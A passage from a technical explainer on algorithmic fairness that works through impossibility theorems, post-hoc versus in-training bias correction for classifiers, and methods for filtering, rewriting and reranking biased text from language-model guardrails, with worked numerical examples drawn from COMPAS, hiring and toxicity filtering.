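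The two sides were mostly calculating different rates from the same table. A defendant who will never reoffend cares about the false positive rate, while a judge looking at a flagged defendant cares about precision. ProPublica did make one data-processing error, which Barenstein (2019) described in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. It inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

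### Why calibrated scores can't also balance the errors

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether any score could have satisfied everybody. They wanted calibration within groups, plus two conditions that adapt equalized odds to scores:

- Balance for the positive class: people whose true label is positive get the same average score in every group.
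- Balance for the negative class: people whose true label is negative get the same average score in every group.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof counts the total score that each group receives. Take the calibrated hiring scores from the first section, where 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2 would do well. The 80 people in Group 1 who score 0.7 receive 56 points between them, and because the score is calibrated, exactly 56 of them are suitable. The same holds at every score, so a group's total score equals its number of suitable applicants. Now let x be the average score of unsuitable applicants and y the average score of suitable ones. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups:

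40x + 60y = 60

70x + 30y = 30

The Group 1 equation gives x = 1.5(1 − y), and the Group 2 equation gives x = 0.43(1 − y). Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have other solutions too.

The hiring scores are far from balanced. Suitable applicants average 0.67 in Group 1 and 0.43 in Group 2, while unsuitable applicants average 0.50 in Group 1 and 0.24 in Group 2. On average, then, unsuitable applicants from Group 1 outscore suitable applicants from Group 2, even though a score of 0.7 means the same thing in both groups.

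When base rates are equal, a company can always satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score, but that score doesn't help distinguish between applicants. A more informative fair score exists only for some data. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete if identical applications must also get the same score, so nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it.

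In practice a company would settle for approximate fairness, and the theorem has a version for that. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or suitable applicants in each group average at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + ¾).

At a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.11. At 5% it is 0.32, so the bound no longer excludes the hiring example, where the base rates differ by 0.30. But the bound is loose, and the example's two equations are much stricter. If the scores stay calibrated and the balance conditions get 5% of slack, the equations still require suitable Group 2 applicants to have an average score of at least 0.93, which no realistic résumé screener would achieve.

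Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and equalized odds when groups have different base rates. A calibrated score's average within each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages must differ. A yes/no decision can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which means that a yes carries no information about the outcome.

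### The same conflict in a yes/no filter

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a matching result for yes/no decisions, and it applies directly to a bias filter. Suppose a share p of N texts is biased, and the filter misses a share FNR of the biased ones. It then catches (1 − FNR)pN texts. If its precision is PPV, every text it rightly flags comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N harmless texts gives the false positive rate:

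FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only the term p/(1 − p), the odds that a text is biased, can differ between them. Their false positive rates must then differ by exactly the ratio of those odds. Here is a filter with a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, with made-up base rates of 30% and 10%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
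|---|---|---|
| Biased texts | 300 | 100 |
| – of these, filter flags | 240 | 80 |
| Harmless texts | 700 | 900 |
| – of these, filter flags | 60 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 2.2% |

A harmless Group 1 text is nearly four times as likely to be flagged. This conflict did not arise in the earlier filter example because half the texts in each dialect were biased.

The company can choose which rate to leave unequal. It could keep the true positive rate at 80% and set both false positive rates to 5%, if it can find a filter that reaches those rates. Precision would then be 87% in Group 1 and 64% in Group 2, and reviewers who noticed that Group 2's flags were less reliable would have a reason to take them less seriously. The company could instead keep precision at 80% and lower Group 1's false positive rate to 2.2%, but the filter would then catch only 21% of Group 1's biased texts.

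A better filter narrows the gap between the false positive rates but doesn't change their ratio. If precision and the true positive rate both rose to 98%, the false positive rates would fall to 0.86% and 0.22%. Few people would object to a gap of 0.6 percentage points, but someone who reports ratios would find the same disparity as before.

The identity also accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. Chouldechova points out that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended. If both groups had the precision (61%) and miss rate (37%) that COMPAS had for all defendants, their false positive rates would still be 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points compared with the actual 21. She also found that the imbalance persists at a stricter cutoff of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

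This doesn't clear COMPAS of bias, because the base rates come from arrest records, which may be biased. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of police who are quicker to decide that members of a minority have violated parole. Neither calibration nor equalized odds rules out such bias in the labels.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

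A company might want to keep its scores calibrated and give up only part of equalized odds. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out how far this can go. They used versions of the error rates that suit scores: the average score of harmless texts, and the average amount by which biased texts fall short of a score of 1. For a calibrated score these two numbers always move together:

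shortfall of biased texts = (1 − p)/p × average score of harmless texts

With calibration fixed, each group has only one quantity left to adjust. The company can therefore equalize one of the two errors across groups, or one weighted sum of them. If the base rates differ, it can equalize two different weighted sums only with a perfect classifier.

The correction starts with the group that has the lower error and makes its scores worse. For a randomly chosen share α of that group's cases, it replaces the score with the group's base rate, which withholds everything the classifier knew about those cases. The scores stay calibrated, because cases picked at random from the group are positive at the base rate. If g₁ is the higher group's error, g₂ the lower group's error, and t₂ the error the lower group would have if everyone in it got the base rate, then

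α = (g₁ − g₂)/(t₂ − g₂).

The filter with base rates of 30% and 10% becomes a calibrated score if each flagged text scores 0.80 in both groups, and each passed text scores 0.086 in Group 1 and 0.022 in Group 2, the shares of passed texts that are biased. Biased texts then score, on average, 0.343 below 1 in Group 1 and 0.356 below 1 in Group 2. Equalizing these shortfalls requires an α of 3.6%, so about 36 of Group 1's 1,000 texts get a score of 0.30 regardless of content. This slightly widens the gap between the two groups' average scores for harmless texts, from 0.107 to 0.113.

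The company would probably rather equalize the two groups' average scores for harmless texts, since the writers of those texts have done nothing wrong. These averages are 0.147 in Group 1 and 0.040 in Group 2. Even if every Group 2 text were scored at the group's base rate, the harmless ones would average only 0.10. The company therefore can't equalize the averages with calibrated scores unless it improves the filter for Group 1.

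Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle with COMPAS. Matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate. On a census income task, the correction equalized one type of error between men and women but widened the gap in the other. It did little harm only on a heart disease task, where the two groups' weighted errors were already close.

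They disliked their method because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and the people it harms are chosen at random. But they also proved that any other algorithm would make at least as many mistakes in total, though it might spread the burden differently. They recommend choosing between calibration and equal error rates in most practical settings, and collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error.

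### What this means for guardrails

None of these proofs depends on how the classifier arrives at its answers. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem covers human decision-makers as well as algorithms. A company therefore can't escape the conflict by retraining its guardrail instead of adjusting the guardrail's verdicts, and the theorems give no reason to prefer retraining. When Pleiss and colleagues trained a classifier on the COMPAS data with equalized odds built in, it matched the error rates but lost calibration, as the output-level correction did.

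Retraining the assistant can remove the conflict between fairness goals for a guardrail, because the guardrail's base rates describe the texts it receives. If 30% of the assistant's letters about Group 1 are biased and 10% of its letters about Group 2 are, training that lowers the first rate to 10% removes the conflict. This option isn't available for the hiring decision, where the base rates describe the applicants.

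Even when base rates are equal, fairness can make overall results worse. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) considers any non-negative loss, such as from a mistake or a badly written letter, and a group for which even the best possible rule has an average loss of c. Let r be everyone else's average loss divided by that group's. When r is at most 1, the overall average loss must be at least r × c, because the group's average loss is at least c and everyone else's is r times the group's. In the earlier filter example, 25% of Group 2's texts got the wrong verdict. If no filter can do better on that dialect, one with equal error in both groups must get at least 25% wrong overall, the same overall error rate the coin flips produced.

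The cost can be anything, so this result extends to generated text if someone can score how bad each text is. Than also argues that limited data causes disparity even when a perfect rule exists. That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it only puts the expected cost ratio at 1/4 or more in the worst case, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

The conflict between calibration and error rates requires true labels and unequal base rates, so it doesn't arise for a test with counterfactual pairs. The theorems allow a model to give both halves of every pair the same answer, but real models still fall short of this. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 language models that grade call-centre agents from transcripts, and between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Accuracy was a poor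 predictor of the flip rate. Two models with accuracies of 81% and 79% had flip rates of 6.3% and 10.9%, respectively.

A company's choice of correction can still create a conflict. The equalized-odds algorithm treats groups differently by design. In the earlier example, it flagged 23% of the Group 1 texts that the filter had passed and none of the Group 2 texts that it had passed. If the filter had passed both dialect versions of the same letter, the corrected filter would flag one and pass the other almost a quarter of the time.

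Passing a pair test doesn't imply demographic parity either. Loftus and colleagues recount that in 1973 Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44.3% of men and 34.6% of women, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. More women had applied to the most selective departments. Changing the gender on an application, but not the department, might well have left the decision unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) shows that predictors can also satisfy demographic parity and fail the counterfactual criterion. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies the causal structures under which the counterfactual criterion coincides with demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration. To use those results, the company has to know which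 causal structure applies, and data alone rarely establish that.

### Fair parts, unfair pipeline

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show how fair components can add up to an unfair pipeline. One of their examples involves people who apply twice, and it carries over to a guardrail that gets a second try. Suppose each harmless letter about Group 1 has a 75% chance of passing. For Group 2, half of the harmless letters always pass and the other half pass 50% of the time, so the average is also 75%. Now let the assistant resubmit every blocked letter once, with a fresh random verdict:

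| Share of harmless letters that get through | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 75% | 75% |
| Two tries, one pass needed | 93.75% | 87.5% |
| Two guardrails, both passes needed | 56.25% | 62.5% |

Retrying disadvantages Group 2. Adding a second guardrail of the same kind disadvantages Group 1 instead, although each guardrail alone has the same false positive rate for both groups.

Dwork and Ilvento hesitate to call the retry result unfair. The second try brings the letters' chances of passing closer together, since the weakest now pass 75% of the time rather than 50%. Restoring equal group rates would mean ignoring real differences between letters. Dwork and Ilvento worry more about cases where group figures look fine but a subgroup loses out. In one of their examples, an advertiser of household goods outbids a job advertiser for ads shown to new mothers. The job advertiser sees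 that it reaches too few women, so it bids more for all of them. It achieves parity by reaching more women without young children, while new mothers still don't see the job ads.

Some ways of combining components preserve fairness. When advertisers compete, the platform can choose one at random and then run only that advertiser's fair classifier, though it will show fewer ads. Dwork and Ilvento add that components which look unfair on their own can combine into a fair system, so one component failing a fairness test doesn't prove the system unfair.

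### "The Impossibility of Fair LLMs"

Anthis and colleagues build on this result. They accept that several criteria can't hold together, and argue further that a general-purpose language model can't be fair by even one nontrivial criterion. Despite the paper's title, this is a conceptual argument and not a theorem. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the claims "were not developed mathematically" and that new fairness frameworks might get around them.

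Part of the argument is that nobody can remove group information from free text without damaging the text, as with the sentence about Alice. A developer can't remove every attribute that is sensitive in some context from the model either, because the model would have little left to work with. Gender, for example, should play no part in a loan decision, but it can be essential in medicine or in an email about a conflict at work where gender matters.

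Anthis and colleagues support their point about unlimited populations and uses with a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be applied to. Some older criteria no longer apply at all. Search engines can try to give websites a fair share of visitors, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee may send no visitors to the sites it learned from.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) comes close to a practical counterexample for a single, defined task. Xian, Wan and Zhao worked with GPT-4o, whose weights are closed, and three open models. For each case, they prompted the model for the probability of every combination of label and group, for instance that a person earns over $50,000 and is Black. They corrected those probabilities using labelled examples, then trained a small classifier on them to satisfy a chosen fairness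 criterion. Nobody had to supply the person's group for the final decision, because the model had estimated it. On five data sets, the method substantially reduced unfairness with a modest loss of accuracy.

This works for one task at a time and needs labelled data for each, which fits what Anthis and colleagues recommend. They want developers to share information about how people use their models, and evaluators to test for specific harms in specific uses. Because nobody could do that by hand for every use, they suggest AI systems could help by simulating users or grading outputs against a fairness rubric. They also think a model might eventually enforce fairness on another model's output according to context, as a more capable version of today's guardrails. They worry that the enforcing model would have its own blind spots, and that its developers might share them.

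## Estimating what late correction costs in accuracy

In the earlier filter example, equalizing the error rates with coin flips caused 70 extra mistakes. No corrector that uses only the filter's output and the group could have done better, but a filter trained to treat both dialects equally might have. A company can therefore lose accuracy from the fairness goal itself, which may reduce the accuracy of even the best fair classifier, and from correcting late. The loss from correcting late is the difference in accuracy between the best fair classifier and the corrected one. It can be zero, or large enough to make the corrected classifier useless.

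### When late correction is free

The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability that a case is positive given everything known about it. Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with this score can correct late and still be as accurate as any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, including one trained on the full applications. The correction needs only the score and the group. The result also holds for demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on the decision, the true label and the group.

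Suppose 100 applicants from Group 1 have a score of 0.7, and the best fair classifier, which uses their whole résumés, accepts 40 of them. Each of the 100 has a 70% chance of being suitable, because the score already takes everything in the résumé into account. On average, 28 of the 40 are suitable, the same number a company would get by accepting 40 of the 100 at random. If the company selects at random but matches the classifier's acceptance rate at every score in each group, it gets the same error rates and accuracy, though not necessarily the same people. It doesn't need to find the best fair classifier first, because the group-specific cutoffs described earlier give the best acceptance rates directly.

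No real score is exactly Bayes-optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from an imperfect one:

error of the corrected classifier ≤ error of the best fair classifier + 2√2 · d

Here d measures how far the score is from the Bayes-optimal one. For each group, true label and cutoff, the share of cases whose score exceeds the cutoff may differ from the share whose true probability exceeds it, and d is the largest such difference. If d is 0.02, late correction lowers accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points. At 0.18 the bound passes 50 points and is no longer informative, because always giving the more common answer is perfectly fair and wrong at most half the time.

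The bound can be far too pessimistic. A score that is always half the true probability has a large d, yet by halving the cutoffs the company can make the same decisions as it would with the true probabilities. A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows the true probabilities, so d can't be measured. A company can check whether its scores are calibrated within groups, but a calibrated score can still be far from the Bayes-optimal one.

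### A classifier that correction ruins

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which late correction removes all of a classifier's accuracy. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and half are suitable. Group membership matches suitability 95% of the time, and Group 1 is the mostly suitable one. A work sample, which is a legitimate basis for judging applicants, matches suitability 90% of the time. Among equally suitable applicants, work sample results are unrelated to group.

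| Group | Work sample | Applicants | Suitable | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 860 | 855 | 0.994 |
| 1 | Fail | 140 | 95 | 0.679 |
| 2 | Pass | 140 | 45 | 0.321 |
| 2 | Fail | 860 | 5 | 0.006 |

The most accurate yes/no rule accepts everyone whose probability is above one half. Here, it accepts all of Group 1 and none of Group 2, and is wrong for 5% of applicants. The work sample doesn't change any decision.

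These verdicts reveal only a person's group, so a corrector that receives them can only accept a random share of each group. Suitable and unsuitable people in a group then have the same chance of being accepted. Equalized odds requires the share to be the same in both groups, and any such lottery is wrong half the time. Accepting everyone who passed the work sample also satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but its error is only 10%. The fairness goal therefore adds five percentage points to the error here, and late correction adds another 40.

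The problem comes from rounding the probabilities to yes or no, and it disappears if the corrector receives the probabilities themselves. A cutoff of 0.8 for Group 1 and 0.2 for Group 2 accepts exactly the people who passed the work sample. The optimality result of Hardt and colleagues therefore holds on the same data.

The example is extreme, because 95% of Group 1 is suitable and only 5% of Group 2, but the most accurate verdict will simply repeat the group whenever group predicts suitability better than the work sample does. If group matched suitability 70% of the time and the work sample 65%, that verdict would be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 35% for the fair rule and 50% for the corrected verdict. With many features, a verdict will rarely repeat the group exactly, so the loss should usually be smaller.

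A score does not always help. Training with squared error estimates the true probability, but training with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, estimates only the verdict. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the best hinge-loss score in this example also depends only on the group. They then trained with squared error but restricted the model to a linear score with one feature. The best such score uses the group, because the group is slightly more informative than the work sample. That score takes only two values, and the best correction gives everybody 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A one-feature score that used the work sample would have been fair, with an error of 0.09.

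Woodworth and colleagues also proved a limit on the added error that is useful in practice. If a classifier's true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most α between two groups, the best exact correction adds at most α to its error rate. If the classifier is no worse than chance, both groups can always reach the higher of their two false positive rates together with the lower of their two true positive rates. In the filter example, the procedure chose that point, (0.30, 0.80). The largest gap there was 20 points, so the correction could have added at most 20 points of error, and it added five. In the hiring example, the gap is 100 points, so the limit gives no useful guarantee.

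A company can calculate α from an ordinary audit before it decides whether to retrain. If the audit finds a gap of two points, correcting the verdicts will add at most two points of error, apart from sampling error.

### Building the constraint into training

Tang and Zhang proved that training with the fairness constraint built in does at least as well as correcting verdicts afterwards, if both minimise the same loss under the same constraint. They showed that correcting verdicts is equivalent to training under an additional restriction, which a classifier trained on the features does not have. Among people who share a group and an original verdict, the corrected classifier must accept suitable and unsuitable people equally often. In the hiring example, everyone in Group 1 has the same verdict, so correction cannot favour the suitable people in that group over the unsuitable ones.

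This doesn't contradict the result about Bayes-optimal scores. Tang and Zhang point out that their theorem is about correcting a yes/no verdict, and that a score contains more information about the true label. Both results describe the best possible classifier, which can't always be found in practice. In Tang and Zhang's experiments with logistic regression, the method of Hardt and colleagues did not have the lowest test error, but it came closest to equalized odds.

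Woodworth and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best fair linear classifier takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that a certain problem in logic is hard. When data is limited, a classifier can also satisfy the fairness constraint on its training examples but violate it on new ones, and this violation can be larger for more complex models.

The paper therefore recommends correcting both during and after training. The first step trains a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint, and the second corrects what remains using fresh data. For two groups, the correction sets only four probabilities, so the amount of data it needs doesn't grow with the complexity of the model. Because the first step has already made the gap small, the limit of α keeps the second step's loss of accuracy small. The method includes late correction, although the paper is often cited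 as a case against it.

They also found a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, under which late correction loses no accuracy even when the score is not Bayes-optimal. It allows a score to correlate with the group only as much as each one's correlation with the true label explains. For linear scores and squared error, the best score that meets this criterion can always be computed from the best unconstrained score and the group. However, error rates can still differ between groups.

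### A test on 11,000 models

None of this shows how often the bad cases occur. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) raised that question about the counterexamples and gave a milder example. It started from a Bayes-optimal predictor whose two error rates differed between groups by 0.24 and 0.40. Closing both gaps completely raised the loss by 0.10, and looser constraints raised it less.

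Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran a far larger test of the correction, which Hardt helped invent. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to it in two ways. Researchers usually required it to equalize error rates exactly but let competing methods leave a gap. The competing methods also often started from a different underlying model, so a better result might only have meant a better model.

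To deal with the first problem, they wrote a linear program that corrects a score until the gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Allowing some gap can preserve a lot of accuracy. In the filter example, a gap of five points would reduce the total number of mistakes from 350 to about 321, removing about 29 of the 70 extra mistakes.

Cruz and Hardt solved the second problem with a method they call unprocessing. The following example uses their steps with made-up figures. Model A, trained in the ordinary way, is 83% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and model B, trained for fairness, is 79% accurate with a gap of five. Neither is better on both counts, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. Unprocessing takes B's scores and picks new cutoffs for each group to maximize accuracy alone. If B then reaches only 81%, A has the better scores. The researcher can then correct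 A until its gap is also five points and compare it with the original B.

They trained 11,000 models on six data sets. Five came from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and were used to predict outcomes such as income and employment. The sixth was a medical survey of about 49,000 people. They compared 20 methods, including four ordinary kinds of model and 16 versions that alter the data or the training for fairness. They ran each method with 50 different settings per test. They took the model with the most accurate scores after unprocessing and corrected it to every level of tolerance.

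The corrected model matched or beat every other model on every data set, at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Solving the linear program usually took only a few seconds, while two of the rival training methods took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training.

Fairness methods in training may still be useful despite this result. In the main experiment with four racial groups, a model trained with one of those methods produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing power may be part of the reason. Their evidence supports correcting whichever model has the most accurate scores, regardless of how it was trained.

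The researchers attribute the absence of bad cases to the data. On tables of numbers and categories, methods such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) probably produce scores close to Bayes-optimal. On the smaller medical data set, the scores may have been further from optimal, and the margins of error were wide. The researchers did not test text or images.

Some evidence suggests that text classifiers will do worse. When Baldini and colleagues trained their largest toxicity model with different random seeds, its religion gap varied widely. If every version had been close to Bayes-optimal, the gaps should have been much more similar.

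### What the corrector gets to see

The theorems and the experiments fit together once one asks what information reaches the corrector. In the hiring example, the lowest error that any fair decision can achieve depends on this alone:

| What is available, besides the group | Lowest fair error |
|---|---|
| The yes/no verdict | 50% |
| A calibrated score that uses only the group | 50% |
| The Bayes-optimal score | 10% |
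| The work sample itself, as in retraining | 10% |

The second row shows the risk of relying on calibration. A score of 0.95 for everyone in Group 1 and 0.05 for everyone in Group 2 is perfectly calibrated within groups, but it is useless for correcting decisions to satisfy equalized odds. The work sample reveals the problem, because 99.4% of Group 1 applicants who passed it are suitable, rather than 95%.

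A score is multicalibrated if its probabilities are right in many overlapping subsets of people, not just in each group. If those subsets included people who passed the work sample, the score would have to use the work-sample result. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proved that a suitably multicalibrated score can be corrected into a nearly optimal fair classifier, so the score need not be Bayes-optimal. The correction handles overlapping groups and requires no new labels. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) obtained a related result in which the developer can train the score before anyone has chosen the loss or the fairness constraint, but must know in advance which groups the constraint will concern.

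These results suggest that a developer could train one good score and each user could correct it for their own purpose. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, take this further by training a model so that later corrections lose little accuracy. They proved that relaxing the fairness constraint recovers more accuracy when cases lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, and their training method moves cases towards that boundary. The user can then change the fairness tolerance without retraining, which would help a company whose regulator tightened the rules after launch.

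On real data, their method beat ordinary correction and was competitive with methods that retrain for each tolerance. They tested demographic parity, so the result doesn't contradict what Cruz and Hardt found for equalized odds. The method requires access to training, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

### Getting more than a verdict from a closed model

A company that rents a language model can sometimes get more information from it by changing the prompt. Xian and colleagues, for example, prompted models for the probability of each combination of label and group. In theory, those probabilities are enough to build the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds when group membership is unavailable at decision time.

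For an income task, the researchers first asked the model whether a person earned more than $50,000 and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then asked for the person's race, once assuming the income was above $50,000 and once assuming it was not. Multiplying the probabilities gives one number for each combination of income and race. These raw numbers can be badly off and can change with the wording of the prompt, so the researchers corrected them with labelled examples before training the final classifier.

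They tried three standard fairness algorithms for training that classifier. Two of their five data sets consisted of text. One contained short biographies, and the classifier had to identify each person's occupation from 28 options without treating men and women differently. The other contained online comments, which the classifier had to sort into toxic and harmless with similar false positive rates whichever religion a comment mentioned. This task is close to what a bias guardrail does, but it was not a hard test of fairness. The most accurate classifier had a weighted gap of only 0.007, partly because this measure gives little weight to rarely mentioned religions.

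The method reduces each case to very few numbers. On Adult, a standard census data set, it used four, compared with 97 for the original table and 4,096 for the internal representation of the smallest open model tested. With fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, the four numbers gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, because a classifier with thousands of inputs overfits such a small sample. With more examples, their performance levelled off, the original table overtook them, and the internal representations eventually did best.

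This pattern matches the theory. Four numbers would be enough if the model's probabilities were Bayes-optimal, but Xian and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. The model's internal representations contain more useful information, but a company can access it only with an open model and enough labelled data.

They also tried leaving out the questions about group membership, which usually made the results worse, with exceptions that are easy to explain. On COMPAS, the model's answers identified a defendant's race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, so asking added little. For the biographies, the 28 occupation probabilities already revealed a person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy, and asking directly raised this to 99.6%.

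All of this requires an interface that returns probabilities. At the time, the interface for GPT-4o, the closed model in the study, returned only the 20 most likely options, so the researchers had to assign a very low value to any of the 28 occupations that were missing. If an interface returns no probabilities, a company can ask the same question several times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence, but both methods give rougher estimates.

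### Where this leaves guardrails

None of these studies measured the loss of accuracy from correcting a bias guardrail on generated text, so the following is an inference. A corrector that has access only to a guardrail's verdict, or only to a finished text, is closer to the setting Woodworth and colleagues studied than to the one Hardt and colleagues studied.

The inference is fairly safe for verdicts, because a guardrail that flags or passes texts is an ordinary classifier and the theorems apply to it directly. Suppose the filter from the earlier example flags both slurs and complaints that quote slurs. A corrector that has only the flags must release flagged texts at random, so it lets through real abuse along with the complaints. If the filter also reported a score, and the complaints tended to score lower, a different cutoff for that dialect would release mostly complaints. How much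 accuracy this would preserve depends on the filter, but the gap in error rates puts an upper limit on the accuracy lost by working from the flags.

The inference for finished text rests on an analogy with the hiring case. Suppose an employee's file says she opened a new office, but the assistant leaves this out of her reference letter and calls her warm instead. An editor who has only the letter can delete "warm" but can't add the missing achievement. An editor who also has the file can add it, and so could a model trained to write fairer letters. The letter has lost information from the file, much as the hiring verdict lost the work sample.

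The analogy has limits because a letter contains far more information than a yes or no, and some bias lies entirely in the wording, such as a demeaning phrase that an editor can remove without further information. A letter also has no true label, so there is no error rate from which to calculate the loss. But in both cases, before paying for retraining, a company can give the corrector more information, such as the guardrail's probabilities or the file from which the assistant wrote the letter.

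## Filtering, rewriting and reranking single texts

When a draft looks biased, a company that corrects finished texts can block it, rewrite it, or have the model write several drafts and keep the fairest one. Each option needs a program that judges how biased a text is, and that program will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken block leaves the user without a perfectly good text, while a mistaken rewrite only changes the text and a mistaken choice among drafts only means sending the second-best one.

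### Blocking and rewriting

IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, a documentation page for the company's AI platform watsonx.ai, describes a typical blocking filter. A classifier splits the model's output into sentences and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain hate speech, abuse or profanity. When a score reaches a threshold set by the customer, the system replaces the flagged text with "[Potentially harmful text removed]". A threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful text than one of 0.8 or 0.9, but it also blocks more harmless text.

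This filter targets hate speech, abuse and profanity, so it is not designed to block a letter that calls a woman warm where it would have called a man a leader. IBM offers a second filter that does cover social bias, but it checks only user input, which here means the manager's prompt and not the resulting letter. The product imposes this restriction, not the detector inside it. *Granite Guardian*, which introduced that detector, describes a family of models that check both prompts and responses and can work alongside any language model.

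Unlike filtering, rewriting still gives the user a text. The simplest method is to ask the model that wrote the text to write it again without bias. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models, with prompts about age, gender, race and religion. GPT-4 scored each response for stereotyping, with higher scores meaning more stereotyping. Across all 32 combinations of model, task and group, rewriting lowered the average score only from 17.2 to 16.7, and it raised the score in ten of them. On three of the four models, the rewritten text also portrayed every group less favourably than the first draft had.

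A rewriter may also make changes that nobody requested, such as the one named in the title of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). If a letter quotes someone, a rewriter meant to remove stereotypes might standardise the person's dialect instead.

### Discarding drafts along the way

Cheng and colleagues' method, BiasFilter, discards unpromising drafts while the model is still writing them. It is a form of rejection sampling, which means generating several outputs and keeping only some.

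The researchers first trained a judge. Five language models each answered 6,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated how stereotyped each of the 30,000 responses was. For each prompt, the researchers paired the least biased response with the most biased one. They kept pairs whose ratings differed by at least 15 points and had people check them, which left 4,195 pairs. They then trained the judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer the less biased response in each pair.

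The judge's score for a draft compares this trained model, π, with a reference model that did not get the training, π_ref:

score = Σₖ (1/k) · log [π(yₖ | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / π_ref(yₖ | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt and yₖ is the draft's k-th token, which is a word or a piece of one. A token raises the score if the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. The factor 1/k gives early tokens more weight. The first quarter of a 512-token text carries about 80% of the total weight, so a stereotype in the last paragraph may not lower a draft's score much if the draft started well.

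Generation then works like this:

1. The base model writes several versions of the first 128 tokens.
2. The judge scores them, and the system keeps the best four.
3. The base model continues the survivors, producing up to eight candidates, and the system again keeps the best four.
4. After four rounds, the system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

BiasFilter lowered the average stereotyping score from 17.2 to 12.5, a much larger improvement than rewriting achieved. It needs only the base model's text, so it also works on closed models. On a set of multi-turn conversations, many of them adversarial, 47% of GPT-4o's conversations still contained bias with BiasFilter, down from 64% without it, averaged over six kinds of task.

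Some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's particular scoring preferences, because GPT-4 both rated the responses that the judge learned from and scored the results. The researchers found that the text remained fluent and varied, but they did not check whether it was still as useful. For a reference letter, that would include checking whether the facts were preserved. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the base model may write eight times as much text as the user receives.

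*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) targets caste and religious bias in India by intervening at every token. A small model proposes the most likely next tokens. A second model, trained on questions about the equality articles of the Indian constitution, then calculates each token's probability after the original text and after a counterfactual version with one key word changed, such as "violent" to "peaceful". The system picks the token whose probability changes least between the two versions, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

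Suppose the name of a caste has a probability of 0.20 after the violent version and 0.02 after the peaceful one, while the word "local" has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09. The divergence is about 0.043 for the caste name and 0.0001 for "local", so the system writes "local".

To measure bias, the researchers hid the names of groups in news passages and counted how often a model filled in the right one. With one pairing of models, the method cut this rate for religious groups by an average of 26 percentage points, a drop of about three quarters. They report that the method adds only 6.3% to the time per token, though a company that rents both models would have to pay for the extra calls.

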